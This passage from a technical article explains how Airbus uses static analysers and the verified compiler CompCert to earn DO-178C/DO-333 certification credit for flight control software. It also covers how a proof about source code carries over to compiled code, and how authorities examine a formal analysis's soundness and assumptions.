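Brahmi and colleagues reported in 2018 that Airbus was using aiT, StackAnalyzer and Fan-C for certification credit on many of its products. Airbus used Astrée on safety-critical control programs "prior to certification", and was still transferring Fluctuat to the development teams.

| Tool | Code analysed | What it establishes | Status in 2018 | Role in the 2020 process |
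|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiT | Binary | Upper limit on execution time | Credit | Not described |
| StackAnalyzer | Binary | Upper limit on stack memory | Credit | Not described |
| Fan-C | C source | Data and control flow match the design | Credit | Not described |
| Astrée | C source | No run-time errors | Used before certification | Automates analysis of accuracy and consistency |
| Fluctuat | Mainly C source | Limits on rounding errors | In transfer | Automates review of accuracy and consistency |

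Using Astrée before certification can still be worthwhile because engineers can find and correct mistakes, such as the double reading of PM1 and PM2, before official verification begins. But without credit, they still have to do the reviews that Astrée could have replaced. Airbus's position on Astrée was unusual, since Souyris and colleagues wrote in 2009 that every formal technique the company had introduced so far had earned credit.

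Miné and Delmas wrote in 2015 that Airbus planned to claim certification credit for Astrée in the near future, to reduce manual reviews and analyses of source code. By then Airbus was using the tool on Level A programs of up to 650,000 lines. It had to qualify the tool before claiming credit.

The slides that Souyris presented in January 2020 show further progress. Brahmi and colleagues list accuracy and consistency analysis among the activities that Astrée automates, along with checks on the assumptions behind unit verification. That analysis is part of a DO-178C objective for source code. A company that relies on Astrée for the analysis without repeating it by hand needs certification credit for the result.

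The plans for Airbus's three new products, which the authority had accepted, therefore probably claimed credit for Astrée, but the slides don't mention credit for Astrée specifically. The slides appear to be the latest detailed public account of how Airbus uses the tool, so whether an authority has granted the credit remains unconfirmed.

### Do these analyses replace tests?

Two papers seem to disagree about whether formal methods can replace tests. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they can for some properties, such as execution time and stack usage. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that Airbus's technology for checking stack usage, execution time, run-time errors and floating-point accuracy "isn't seen as an alternative to testing".

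A real disagreement is unlikely, because Hervé Delseny of Airbus and Virginie Wiels of Onera co-authored both papers. The difference comes from the objectives each paper discusses.

Brown and colleagues were explaining what the supplement would allow for the executable object code. aiT and StackAnalyzer analyse this code directly, so their results can serve as evidence about the program that will run on the aircraft. AbsInt explains that time and stack usage are checked at this level because the compiler, the linker and the hardware all affect them. The main relevant objective in Table FM.A-6 is compatibility with the target computer. If a low-level requirement sets a time limit, the analysis can also help show compliance with it.

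Moy and Ledinot were describing which activities Airbus had replaced. The same properties also count towards objective 6 in Table FM.A-5, the accuracy and consistency of the source code, which companies meet with reviews and analyses. A tool that calculates a stack limit can therefore replace a manual analysis without removing any tests. Unit proof, the main subject of their article, did remove tests. The article also gives Airbus's calculations of time and stack limits as examples of formal analysis of the binary, so Moy and Ledinot did not dispute that these results are evidence about the compiled program.

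For the pump requirement, aiT can show that the pump task never exceeds its share of the permitted tenth of a second, which no practical number of tests could establish. The analysis replaces the search for the slowest possible run, but the integration test on the real computer is still needed.

Astrée could replace more tests. Before Astrée, Airbus guarded against run-time errors with design and coding rules, source code reviews and tests. Miné and Delmas expected the tool to reduce reviews first and robustness tests later. They also expected Airbus to delete some defensive code. For example, if Astrée proves that a divisor is never zero, engineers can remove the check for zero. This makes the program slightly faster and eliminates a branch that normal tests would never reach, so engineers no longer have to explain that gap in structural coverage.

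In 2018, Brahmi and colleagues suggested a similar reduction in unit tests as a possible future extension. If static analysis guarantees that a function never receives values outside a certain range, testers could leave those values out. The 2020 slides describe Astrée as automating analyses and checking assumptions, but don't mention any reduction in robustness tests.

Miné and Delmas made the reduction in robustness tests depend on a verified compiler, because Astrée analyses only the C source.

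## How does a proof about source code carry over to the compiled program?

A unit test runs the compiled program, so it checks what the compiler did with the function as well as the source code. A proof about the source code leaves the compiler's output unchecked, as Souyris and colleagues point out, so a company that replaces unit tests with proofs needs another check on the compiler.

The 2010 draft of DO-333 added an objective called property preservation between source and object code. Brown and colleagues explain that a company that verifies the translation can infer from a proof about the source code that the object code is also correct. They compare this to measuring structural coverage on the source code, which also applies to the compiled program only if the two correspond.

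### How compilation can break a proof

The simplest cause is a bug in the compiler. Leroy (2014), in *Compiler verification*, a talk by the French computer scientist who led the development of the compiler CompCert, shows a program that amounts to two lines:

```c
unsigned x = 2;
unsigned t = -(x / 2) / 2;
```

Here x / 2 is 1. Unsigned 32-bit numbers cannot be negative, so −1 wraps round to 4,294,967,295, and half of that, rounded down, is 2,147,483,647. A proof tool would correctly derive this value for t. But the widely used compiler GCC miscompiled the program in versions from at least 3.1.0 to 4.7.2, whatever the processor or optimisation settings, even with optimisation turned off.

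Compiler options can also change a result. In C, a + b + c means (a + b) + c. If a is 16,777,216 and b and c are both 1, the result in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is still 16,777,216, because of the rounding described earlier. Some compilers have an option that lets them regroup additions for speed. They may then calculate a + (b + c), which is 16,777,218. A proof that the result never exceeds 16,777,216 would hold for the source but not for the compiled program.

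A compiled program can misbehave because of an error in the source code rather than the compiler. One such error is a write outside an array, whose effect the C standard leaves undefined. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) describes three possible outcomes. The write may land in unused memory and do no harm, it may overwrite the function's return address, or the compiler may delete it because nothing uses the value. A compiler cannot preserve the meaning of a program whose behavior is undefined, so every method of showing property preservation depends on first excluding such errors.

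### Fixed code patterns and traceability

The traditional solution is to keep the compiled code simple enough for engineers to match it to the source. At Level A, they have to do some of this matching even if they verify the program only by testing, because a compiler may add instructions that correspond to nothing in the source, such as checks on array bounds. Coverage measured on the source would not show whether the tests had exercised those instructions.

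*Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues) describes how Airbus checks the compiled code of flight control programs. Engineers draw the control laws as diagrams built from a small library of symbols, such as additions, filters and delays. A qualified code generator translates each diagram into a sequence of C fragments, one per symbol. Airbus turns off the compiler's optimisations, so each symbol always compiles to one of a few known patterns of instructions. Engineers test every pattern to the MC/DC criterion, and after each compilation a tool checks that the program contains only tested patterns.

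Reviewing all the generated code instead would be too slow and expensive. A program may have a million lines, and the team has only a few days to code and verify a new version. Leroy writes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that manual reviews of unoptimised assembly code do not fully solve the problem either.

Checking only that the compiled program's structure matches the source would not reveal the GCC bug, because a program can have the right branches in the right order and still calculate the wrong number. Airbus's method guards against this by testing the patterns. It works better for generated code, which repeats the same symbols thousands of times, than for handwritten functions, which all differ.

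Some verification projects trust the compiler. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* describes a tool that checks generated C programs but relies on the Clang compiler. Its *Extended Experience Report* (2026) justifies this by citing Clang's extensive testing and the simple subset of C involved, and leaves users to ensure that a different compiler or different options do not change the program's behaviour. This would not be enough for flight control software. Bedin França and colleagues write that a good service record is not an acceptable justification for such critical development tools.

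### Checking each compilation

Translation validation uses a separate program, called a validator, to compare the source and compiled code after every compilation. If the validator can show that they behave the same way, the company uses the compiled code. This method doesn't require knowing how the compiler works internally.

No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so any validator must reject some correct translations. A validator may also have bugs that make it accept incorrect code. A proof that it never accepts incorrect code gives as strong a guarantee as a proof of the compiler, and may be easier if the validator is the smaller program.

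In 2009, Airbus was considering both translation validation and a proved compiler. Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues judged in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (2012) that one existing approach to validation would be more complex to qualify and bring into industrial use. Airbus's trials used CompCert, whose developers had proved the compiler itself but used proved validators for some of its optimisations.

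### What the CompCert theorem guarantees

CompCert translates C into assembly language, a readable form of machine code. Its developers used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, both to write most of the compiler and to prove it correct. The correctness theorem concerns a program's observable behaviour: whether it stops, runs for ever or "goes wrong" by performing an undefined operation, and the sequence of its inputs and outputs. Reads and writes of volatile variables count as inputs and outputs because they may reach hardware, but ordinary calculations and memory accesses do not.

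Leroy states the theorem as follows, where S is the source program, C the compiled program and B a behaviour:

∀ S, C, B ∉ Wrong: Comp(S) = OK(C) ∧ S ⇓ B ⟹ C ⇓ B

Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler produced C from S without reporting an error. S ⇓ B means that S runs with behaviour B, and Wrong is the set of behaviours that go wrong. If compilation succeeds and the source program runs without going wrong, the compiled program behaves in the same way.

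It follows that any specification of observable behaviour that holds for the source also holds for the compiled program:

S ⊨ Spec ⟹ C ⊨ Spec

Suppose engineers have proved that the fuel pump program writes OFF to the pump's output after 41 consecutive low readings. If the readings and the output are volatile, they are part of the observable behaviour, so the compiled program writes OFF at the same point in the sequence. The compiler's developers proved its correctness theorem once for all programs, so Airbus does not need a new compiler proof when the pump program changes.

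The formula assumes that the source program has only one possible behaviour for given inputs, but C sometimes allows several. For example, if a program adds the results of two functions and each prints a letter, the compiler may choose which function to call first. Leroy and colleagues' version of the theorem therefore requires only that the compiled program behaves in a way the source allows. An engineer who proves a property for one order of calls has to make sure that the compiler uses that order, or prove the property for both.

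CompCert compiles a program in a series of small translations, called passes. For each pass, the developers proved that the steps of the program before the translation correspond to steps of the program after it. They then combined these results into one theorem for the whole chain. By 2016 the proof was 100,000 lines of Coq and had taken six person-years.

A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so the developers rely on ordinary testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs people need. The theorem also does not cover execution time or stack use, which are not part of the observable behaviour, so Airbus still needs its analyses of the binary for those.

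### What lies outside the proof

Several steps between the C file and the executable are outside the theorem:

| Step | Inside the proof? |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing the C file | No |
| Parsing | Yes, since 2014 |
| Type-checking and simplifying the C code | No |
| Translation to assembly language, including optimisation | Yes |
| Expanding some shorthand instructions, such as memory copies | No |
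| Printing the assembly code, assembling and linking | No |

CompCert calls an ordinary assembler and linker to produce the executable. After each compilation, a separate tool called Valex compares the executable with CompCert's own version of the assembly code, a check that is not part of the theorem.

*Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists less visible assumptions that the proof also depends on. Coq's logic must be sound, and Coq must correctly translate the compiler into OCaml, a programming language whose own compiler has not been proved correct. If part of the program comes from another compiler, both compilers must also use the same convention for passing values between functions.

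The mathematical descriptions of C and the processor have to be right too. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) lists both among the places where a mistake could lead to incorrect code. If the description of an instruction differed from what the chip does, the theorem would still be true but the program could fail.

For a company that uses unit proof, the proof tool and the compiler must also interpret C in the same way. Because WP assumes no overflow, it may prove that c + 1 is greater than c. CompCert gives signed overflow a definite result, so it would correctly compile a program in which c + 1 becomes negative, and the proved property would still fail. Airbus therefore still needs Astrée's overflow check.

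Even with these exclusions, CompCert leaves far less to trust than an ordinary compiler does. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&amp;C Platform* (2026) cites studies that tested compilers on artificially generated C programs and found CompCert's bug rate to be orders of magnitude lower than usual. The platform's developers also strictly avoid CompCert's unproved extensions.

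### Airbus's trials on flight control code

Airbus was interested in CompCert partly because fixed code patterns make programs slow. Without optimisation, a symbol that adds two numbers takes four instructions: two to load the numbers from memory, one to add them and one to store the result. The next symbol has to load that result back from memory. CompCert can often keep all three values in the processor's registers, leaving only the addition.

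In the first trial, published in 2011, Bedin França and colleagues compiled about 2,500 files from a prototype close to real flight control software. They used CompCert for the application and the existing compiler, whose name they kept confidential, for the operating system. AbsInt's timing tool then calculated upper limits on execution time for an MPC755 processor. The table compares the results with the existing compiler's unoptimised code:

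| Compiler | Execution time limit | Code size | Cache reads | Cache writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | −12.0% | −25.7% | −76.4% | −65.1% |
| Existing compiler, optimised except for register use | −0.5% | +0.8% | +19.9% | +23.4% |
| Existing compiler, fully optimised | −18.4% | −38.2% | −81.8% | −76.6% |

Almost all the benefit came from better use of registers. CompCert saved about two-thirds as much time as full optimisation by the existing compiler would have, but Airbus could not use full optimisation without losing its fixed patterns.

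The second trial was larger, with about 3,600 files equivalent to a whole flight control program and a library of 145 symbols. The average limit per task fell by 10.6% and code size by 13.8%. Bedin França and colleagues call the time saving significant by flight control standards, but it varied a good deal between diagrams. The slowest diagrams gained only 3.8%, mainly because they spent much of their time waiting for hardware. A few diagrams became slower.

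Both trials measured the performance of CompCert's code, not its correctness. They also raised a problem for verification, because Airbus verifies each symbol separately, while the theorem covers only the program's observable behaviour. If an optimising compiler merges two symbols or discards a value that passes between them, the compiled program may have no result that corresponds to the proved one.

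The teams solved this with annotations, which an engineer places in the C code like this:

```c
__builtin_annot("x is %1 and y is %2", x, y);
```

CompCert's theorem counts an annotation of the variables x and y as observable behaviour, as if it printed their values. The compiled program must therefore reach the annotation at the same point in the sequence of observable events as the source program, with the same values. The annotation produces no instructions, only a comment in the assembly code that records where the compiler put x and y. Annotations at the start and end of each symbol extend the guarantee to that symbol's inputs and results.

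Annotations also help the timing tool. If a program looks up an entry in a table of ten, the tool may not detect that the index is between 0 and 9, and its upper bound on the running time is then far too high. Airbus used to supply the range at a fixed place in each code pattern, which is impossible when the patterns vary. With CompCert, the engineer writes the range in the C code, and the comment shows which register it applies to.

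The second trial used annotations on the symbols' inputs and outputs throughout. This may partly explain why code size fell less, since the compiler had to keep more values available, but the program and the version of CompCert had also changed.

### Credit for the compiler

After the trials, Airbus had to decide how to present CompCert's proof to the certification authorities. It could qualify the whole compiler, which under DO-178B meant planning, developing, verifying and documenting it to standards comparable to those for the flight control software. Alternatively, it could use the proof in additional automatic analyses showing that each compilation was correct. Bedin França and colleagues expected qualifying a compiler to take intensive work to earn the authorities' trust.

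By 2018 Airbus was transferring CompCert to operational projects to optimise Level A software. Brahmi and colleagues report that the compiler's guarantee also let the new process avoid the usual Level A traceability analysis between source and compiled code. They list a redesign of the Multi-Function Computer for ATR's regional aircraft among the next projects to use that process.

In March 2026 the CompCert project reported that its compiler had been qualified for the new version of that computer on the ATR 42 and 72. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, did the work with guidance from Airbus. AbsInt and the project describe this as the first time an applicant could claim credit under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 for using a compiler. If so, Airbus's earlier unit proofs must have relied on other evidence of property preservation.

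AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* explains that the credit supports the property preservation objective, even when the compiler optimises the code. Proofs about the source can then replace some of the tests for compliance with low-level requirements and for robustness. The compiler's proof cannot replace those tests by itself, because CompCert also translates faulty functions faithfully. The announcement does not specify the authority, the software level or how many tests the ATR project avoided.

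An applicant still has to supply evidence for everything the theorem assumes. DO-178B already required the verification plan to state all assumptions about the correctness of the compiler, linker and loader. With CompCert, these include the absence of undefined behaviour in the source and the correctness of the unproved steps. Integration tests on the target computer provide some of this evidence, because they run the final executable that the assembler and linker produce.

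## How do authorities examine the soundness and assumptions of an analysis?

Every formal analysis, including CompCert's theorem, depends on conditions that it does not establish. For example, a proof that a fuel pump stops on time may assume that the gauge never sends a value above 4,095. The proof can be free of errors even if that assumption is false. DO-333 therefore requires an applicant to justify the method and its assumptions as well as present the result.

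### What the applicant has to justify

As Brown and colleagues describe the 2010 draft, an applicant who uses a formal analysis to meet an objective has to do three things:

- verify that every notation is formal, with a mathematically defined syntax and semantics;
- justify the soundness of each analysis method;
- describe and justify every assumption, for example about the target computer or the range of the data.

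In the published supplement, these requirements belong to a group of added objectives. The *Transition from Requirements Review Checklist* (2022), a peer-review template, lists four of them for high-level requirements. The examples in the last column apply them to the fuel pump.

| Objective in FM.A-3 | What the reviewer checks | Possible evidence for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| FM8 | The analysis cases and procedures are correct, and all assumptions are justified | The gauge's data sheet, which gives its range as 0 to 4,095 |
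| FM9 | The results are correct, and someone has explained any unexpected ones | The tool's log, with a reason for each formula it failed to prove |
| FM10 | The formalisation of the requirements is correct | A signed review that compares the formula with the English |
| FM11 | The method is correctly defined, justified and appropriate | A definition of the notation and an argument that the analysis is sound |

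According to Brown and colleagues, the draft required only that the method be correctly defined and justified. The published objective also requires the method to be appropriate, which excludes evidence that is sound but irrelevant. For example, a sound stack analysis is not evidence that the pump stops after 41 low readings.

Cofer wrote sample answers in 2012 for the cockpit window software that Rockwell Collins had checked with a model checker. For the notation, Cofer cited published definitions of the temporal logic. The program that translated the Simulink and Stateflow diagrams for the model checker defined them formally, with a rule for each kind of diagram element. For soundness, Cofer cited papers on the model checker's algorithms. On assumptions, Cofer wrote only that all the necessary ones "are justified". An auditor could do little with this answer because it repeats the requirement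 without naming an assumption.

A translation rule gives each diagram element an exact meaning, but Simulink may give that element a different one. If the rule for a delay were wrong by one cycle, the notation would still be formal and the analysis sound, but the proof would be about a different design. Rockwell Collins tested the generated code conventionally, which could reveal such a mistake.

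Joyce listed four places where soundness can fail: the formalism, the software tools, any axioms that engineers add, and the assumptions about the subject matter. Axioms are easy to overlook. Suppose an engineer adds a rule to help a solver: the square root of a number is never larger than the number. This is true from 1 upwards but false for 0.25, whose square root is 0.5. The solver could then prove that 0.5 is at most 0.25, and from that contradiction it could prove anything.

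Assumptions can also contradict each other. Cofer listed false hypotheses among the common errors the supplement was meant to prevent. If a contract requires a reading to be both below 0 and above 100, no input satisfies the precondition, so every postcondition is provable. One way to rule this out is to give input values that satisfy all the assumptions at once.

### Conservative representation

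A formal model usually leaves out some detail of what it describes. The draft required the model to be a conservative representation. Joyce quotes this as meaning that any statement true of the model is also true of the original.

Joyce illustrated this with a system that switches electrical power on or off in response to a stream of inputs, x, y and z. An engineer wants to simplify the model by leaving out y. This table gives the simplest behaviour that fits the conclusions Joyce drew:

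| Power now | After x | After y | After z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | On | Off |
| On | On | On | Off |

Suppose Model 1 deletes the y column, so only x can switch the power on. Model 2 also omits y, but it allows the power to come on at any time, without specifying a cause.

Both models imply that after x the power stays on until the next z, which is true of the real system because y never switches the power off. Model 1 also implies that after z the power stays off until the next x. This is false, because z followed by y switches the power on, and a technician who relied on it could touch a live wire. Model 2 is the conservative one because it does not imply this.

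The difference is easier to see in terms of sets. Let B(S) be all the behaviours of the real system with y hidden from view, and B(M) all the behaviours of the model. The model is conservative if

B(S) ⊆ B(M).

Anything true of every behaviour in the larger set is also true of every behaviour in the smaller one. The inputs x, z, y switch the power on, off and on again. With y hidden, the power seems to come back by itself. Model 2 includes this behaviour, but Model 1 does not.

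However, Model 2 can prove less. In the real system, the power stays off after z if neither x nor y arrives, but Model 2 cannot prove this because it has no y. The guarantee also covers only statements about all behaviours, such as "always" and "never", because a model with extra behaviours may show that something is possible when the real system can never do it.

Requirements are harder to represent conservatively than systems. Suppose the English requirement is to switch the pump off within 100 milliseconds, but an engineer writes 120 in the formula. Every statement that follows from a limit of 120 also follows from a limit of 100, so the formula meets the literal definition of a conservative representation. But a program that takes 110 milliseconds satisfies the formula and violates the requirement.

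A formula that the code must satisfy therefore has to be at least as strict as the English requirement. If the English allows 100 milliseconds, a limit of 80 in the formula is safe for checking the code. But it isn't safe for showing that the high-level requirement complies with a system requirement of 90 milliseconds. The proof would succeed, yet a programmer working from the English could write code that takes 95. Only a limit of exactly 100 works for both purposes, so a reviewer needs to know what each proof uses the formula for. The example suggests that conservative representation is not enough to prevent false results in theorem proving, a question Joyce listed as open at the end of the talk.

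### Where assumptions come from

A unit proof covers one function and depends on many assumptions about the rest of the program. Brahmi and colleagues describe how, as of 2018, Airbus used other tools to check many of these assumptions. The table sorts the assumptions by source.

| Source | Example of an assumption | Airbus's check | Left to people or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined behaviour and overflow | Adding one to a counter does not overflow | Astrée | Investigating any alarm |
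| Memory | Two pointers refer to separate memory | Astrée | The program's memory map |
| Called functions | A called function changes only its declared outputs | Fan-C, and the called function's own proof or tests | Some preconditions |
| Input ranges | The gauge sends 0 to 4,095 | Astrée, for values inside the program | Ranges of inputs from the hardware |
| Real arithmetic | Rounding errors are negligible | Fluctuat | Deciding how much error is acceptable |
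| Target computer | An integer has 32 bits | Tool settings generated from the design | Running the program on the real computer |

**Undefined behaviour** comes first because it might invalidate any proof of a program's requirements, as Souyris and colleagues wrote in 2009. A company whose proof method does not detect it must therefore check for it separately, with a tool or by hand.

WP's proofs assume that neither arithmetic nor conversions between number types overflow, which makes more of the proofs automatic. If a function stores a fuel quantity of 300 kg in an 8-bit variable, which holds values only up to 255, the stored value is 300 − 256 = 44. A proof that ignored the overflow would show that the pump keeps running, but the real program would stop the pump because the stored quantity is below 50. Astrée checks the whole program for such overflows.

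**Pointers** need a similar check. Consider a function that ends with these lines:

```c
*limit = 50;
*count = 0;
```

The limit ends at 50 if `limit` and `count` refer to separate memory, and at 0 if they refer to the same location. WP assumes they are separate but cannot confirm this from the function alone, because the callers supply the addresses. Astrée can confirm it because it also analyses the callers. However, Brahmi and colleagues listed automatic verification of memory mappings as a future extension, so another kind of check had to cover the program's layout in memory.

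A proof tool represents each **called function** by its contract, a description of what the function does. AdaCore gives the example of a procedure that replaces every occurrence of one value in an array by repeatedly calling a search function. Under its contract, the search function returns a position where the value occurs, or −1 if there is none. The proof of the procedure uses only that contract, whether or not anyone has proved that the search function satisfies it.

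The contract does not require the search to return the first occurrence. In the array 7, 3, 7, the search could return the third position. The procedure would then replace that 7, reach the end of the array and stop, leaving the first 7 unchanged. A sound tool therefore cannot prove the procedure correct from this contract, even if the actual search function always returns the first occurrence. A proof that fails because a contract is too weak is inconvenient but safe. However, a false contract can make a proof succeed when it should not, so the team also has to prove or test the called function.

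Airbus's stubs assume less about what a called function calculates, but they still make assumptions. In a published example from Brahmi and colleagues, the stub assumes that the function returns normally and changes no program data except its declared outputs. If the real function also changed a global variable that the caller used, the caller's proof would be wrong. Fan-C, the data-flow checker, can detect the undeclared change.

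**Input ranges** come from the software design, which Airbus's tools use to list the program's inputs with their ranges and the ranges expected for its outputs. Astrée takes the input ranges as given and checks whether the outputs stay within theirs. It can therefore confirm a range inside the program, but not that a sensor's readings stay within the range on its data sheet. Moy and Ledinot give a sensor's range as their example of an assumption that has to be "known, understood, and justified".

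Tools can check a large share of the internal ranges. In Dassault Aviation's experiments on flight control software, engineers had to verify a few hundred assumptions, typically about the ranges of values passed to library functions. Moy and Ledinot report that abstract interpretation proved about 85% of them and deductive proof the rest.

**Rounding** matters because WP's proofs can treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. Suppose a result must not exceed 100. Let r be the exact result and f the one the computer calculates. If WP proves that r ≤ 99.9, and Fluctuat proves that f and r differ by at most 0.01, then

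f ≤ r + 0.01 ≤ 99.91.

The requirement holds for the real program because the margin of 0.1 is larger than the rounding error. A proof that r ≤ 100 would have left no margin.

A small rounding error can have a large effect if it changes which branch the program takes. Adding 0.1 ten times in the common 64-bit floating-point format gives 0.9999999999999999. If the program then checks whether the sum is at least 1, the check fails, though it would pass in exact arithmetic. Engineers therefore have to show that rounding cannot change the outcome of such a check, or that both branches are acceptable.

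The target computer determines how large the program's numbers can be. A limit of 50,000 grams fits in a 32-bit integer but not in a signed 16-bit one, whose maximum is 32,767. Airbus generates Astrée's settings for such conventions from the design, so engineers do not have to enter them separately. But if the design describes the computer wrongly, the analysis will be wrong too, and only a comparison with the hardware can reveal the error.

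A proof may also rest on assumptions about other tasks running on the same computer. Brahmi and colleagues note that a volatile variable may need no special treatment in a proof if it is protected by a semaphore, a lock that makes tasks take turns with shared data. The proof then treats the variable as ordinary memory, which is correct only if every task uses the lock when accessing it. In 2009, Souyris and colleagues knew of no industrial tool that could prove the absence of simultaneous accesses. Later versions of Astrée can report such accesses.

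### Where the chain of tools ends

Astrée has its own assumptions, including the input ranges and the description of the computer. Using it to check WP's assumptions is still worthwhile, because this replaces thousands of assumptions about individual functions with a shorter list about the whole program and its surroundings. The reasoning also does not appear to be circular, because in the published account Astrée analyses the code without relying on WP's proofs.

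Brahmi and colleagues wrote that reviewers still had to validate "some preconditions on procedures", and suggested that static analysis could do this in future. They did not say which preconditions or how many.

The design of the stubs may explain why this work was left over. The published stub records the arguments of each call but contains no precondition for the caller to satisfy. If the pump function requires a counter between 0 and 41, a caller's proof with a stub like this would succeed even if the caller passed 50. SPARK's proof tool, by contrast, tries to prove the precondition at every call. At Airbus, Astrée could catch the mistake if the design declared the precondition as a simple range. A reviewer would have to check a more complicated precondition, such as that a table is sorted.

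### How the examination works

The authority begins examining the evidence before a project ends. In *Formal Methods in Aerospace*, Wiels describes certification as a negotiation between the company and EASA or the FAA throughout development. The negotiation is separate for each aircraft and starts from the existing standards. The parties record any special conditions in documents that EASA calls Certification Review Items and the FAA calls issue papers.

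DO-333 changes what the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification must contain, but its table on liaison with the authority marks the liaison process as unchanged. An applicant who followed only the table could submit a plan without the information about formal methods. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's topic paper FTP1033 (2022) corrects this and tells applicants to cite section FM.11.1, which contains the modified requirements.

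FAA reviewers traditionally examine software at four points, called stages of involvement, and EASA has used a similar sequence. The stages are the same whether or not a project uses proofs. The last column shows where DO-333's additional evidence would fit.

| Stage | What reviewers examine | Additional evidence for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | Plans and standards | The method, the argument for its soundness, and the objectives it will serve |
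| 2. Development | Requirements, design and code | The formulas and the reviews that compare them with the English |
| 3. Verification | Test cases, results and coverage | Proof results, checks of assumptions, and the activities that replace structural coverage |
| 4. Final review | Completed evidence and open problems | Any proof or assumption that is still unresolved |

Agreement with the authority at the planning stage matters more for proofs than for tests. A company can write more test cases if the authority rejects some, but if the authority rejects the argument for soundness after the company has proved 3,000 functions, the company may have to test them all.

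The reviewer might not work for the authority. The FAA delegates much of this work to Designated Engineering Representatives, who are private engineers it authorises, and to authorised units inside manufacturers. EASA relies on approved design organisations, whose engineers verify compliance independently of the designers. EASA decides how much to examine directly based partly on how novel the design or the method of showing compliance is, so a company's first use of proofs should attract more of its attention than later uses.

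According to Cofer, an applicant explains which tool the team used, why it is acceptable, how many tests the team ran and why that number is enough. The results come last, "almost incidentally". Proof results are even less informative by themselves than test results, since the output of a successful proof may be a single line saying that the tool proved everything.

An auditor who wanted more than that line could follow one requirement through the whole process. For the pump, the auditor would read the English requirement and the formula beside it, then find the record of the review that compared them. Engineers on the Rockwell Collins project kept each requirement and its formulas together in a requirements database, which would make this step easy. The auditor could then choose one assumption, such as the range of the gauge, and ask for the data sheet and the Astrée report that relied on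 it. The auditor could also reasonably ask for a list of every warning that engineers had dismissed, with their reasons. Airbus's process tool already produces a summary of the justified and unjustified warnings from its design checker.

Reviewers benefit from explanations as well as links. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, whose company sells a tool for managing certification data, says that audits are much easier when the FAA's delegates can see why lower-level requirements follow from higher-level ones. He was describing conventional projects, but a reviewer comparing a formula with an English sentence needs the same kind of explanation.

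No authority or applicant appears to have published a record of an audit of a formal analysis, so it is unknown how closely real audits follow this pattern. Souyris and colleagues report the argument Airbus gave the authorities for replacing structural coverage, but not the questions the authorities asked. Moy wrote in 2017 that the process for using SPARK under DO-333 had been discussed with the FAA and EASA for the benefit of future applicants. These discussions do not show that the authorities had approved any evidence.

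The best public examples were written as illustrations. In 2012, NASA commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins because it expected applicants to need more guidance than DO-333 provides. The resulting report, *DO-333 Case Studies*, is meant to help both applicants and authorities, and states that it does not represent a complete certification effort. It shows new applicants what evidence experts would submit, but does not record what auditors have rejected.

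### When an assumption fails

Suppose a reviewer discovers that the gauge sends 65,535 when a wire breaks, a value outside the range that the proof assumed.

The team could extend the assumption to all 16-bit values and rerun the proof. If the proof fails, the code needs a check for 65,535, and someone has to write a requirement for what the pump should do when the wire breaks. The team could also keep the original assumption and prove that an earlier function always filters out 65,535. If the code already handles the value but the proof is too difficult, the team could test the function instead. In each case, the project's usual problem-reporting and change-control rules apply.

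The team also has to find every other proof that relied on the same range. This is straightforward if the range is in the design and the tools track what depends on it, as they do at Airbus. An engineer can then change the range once, and the tools repeat the affected analyses. If each engineer has written the range separately in a contract or a comment, the team may miss some of those proofs.

An assumption may also fail after the aircraft enters service, for example because an airline installs a different gauge. AdaCore suggests leaving precondition checks active in the final program so that a component can detect invalid input during flight. This would catch a counter of 50 in the pump function. But the program then needs a safe response to a failed check, the checks take processor time, and the team has to verify the code that performs them.

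### What counts as evidence of soundness?

DO-333 does not settle Joyce's question about what evidence of soundness an applicant should submit. In 2017, Moy still regarded the lack of agreement on how to apply the supplement as a major obstacle to its use.

Applicants can support a claim of soundness with at least two kinds of evidence. One is published proofs, which Cofer cited for the model-checking algorithms. Another is the material that supports a tool's qualification, which AdaCore expects to address soundness. Published proofs are good evidence for a well-known algorithm, which many specialists have examined over decades, but weaker evidence for a new combination of methods or for rules that one company has added. They also do not show that a particular program implements the algorithm correctly, which is a matter for tool qualification.

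Joyce defended the lack of a common standard as a result of the committee's neutrality between techniques, which was also meant to leave room for future methods. The argument is reasonable, because evidence that suits an interval analyser would make little sense for a proof assistant. But without a common standard, two auditors could reach different decisions about the same method. Published examples of accepted arguments would reduce that risk without favouring any technique.

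### Can reviewers read the formulas?

A formula is useful to a reviewer only if the reviewer can understand it. In Airbus's data transfer example, an engineer defines a short name, `dma_busy`, for the condition that a transfer is in progress. The tools translate this condition into the following formula for the proof:

```c
((RD_uint32_value(&(*DMA_channel).SR, 0)
   & 0x00000004U) >> 2) != 0
```

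Few systems engineers would recognise this as "the channel is busy", and they might miss a wrong digit in the mask. Joyce asked whether to limit the number and complexity of the requirements that a single theorem-proving result can cover.

Airbus has people write and review the shorter version, while a compiler produces the longer one. This works well as long as the compiler is correct, so Airbus has to justify relying on it. Since a computer can evaluate the shorter formulas, a reviewer who cannot follow the logic could also try a few register values and check whether the formula gives the expected results. For example, if the busy and error bits are both 1, the result should be BUSY.

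Trying sample values in a formula cannot show that it is right in every case, and does not help with unwritten assumptions. But the informal pseudo-code that Airbus used before also needed interpretation. A short formula next to the English sentence gives a reviewer with some training in the notation more to check than pseudo-code did.

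## Why would an authority trust a proof tool?

Published proofs can show that an algorithm is sound, but the program that implements it may still have bugs. If Alt-Ergo, the solver behind Airbus's unit proofs, accepted a false formula, Airbus would treat a faulty function as proved and skip the unit tests that might have exposed it. RTCA's tool qualification standard, DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe), contains the rules for guarding against this.

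### When does a tool need qualification?

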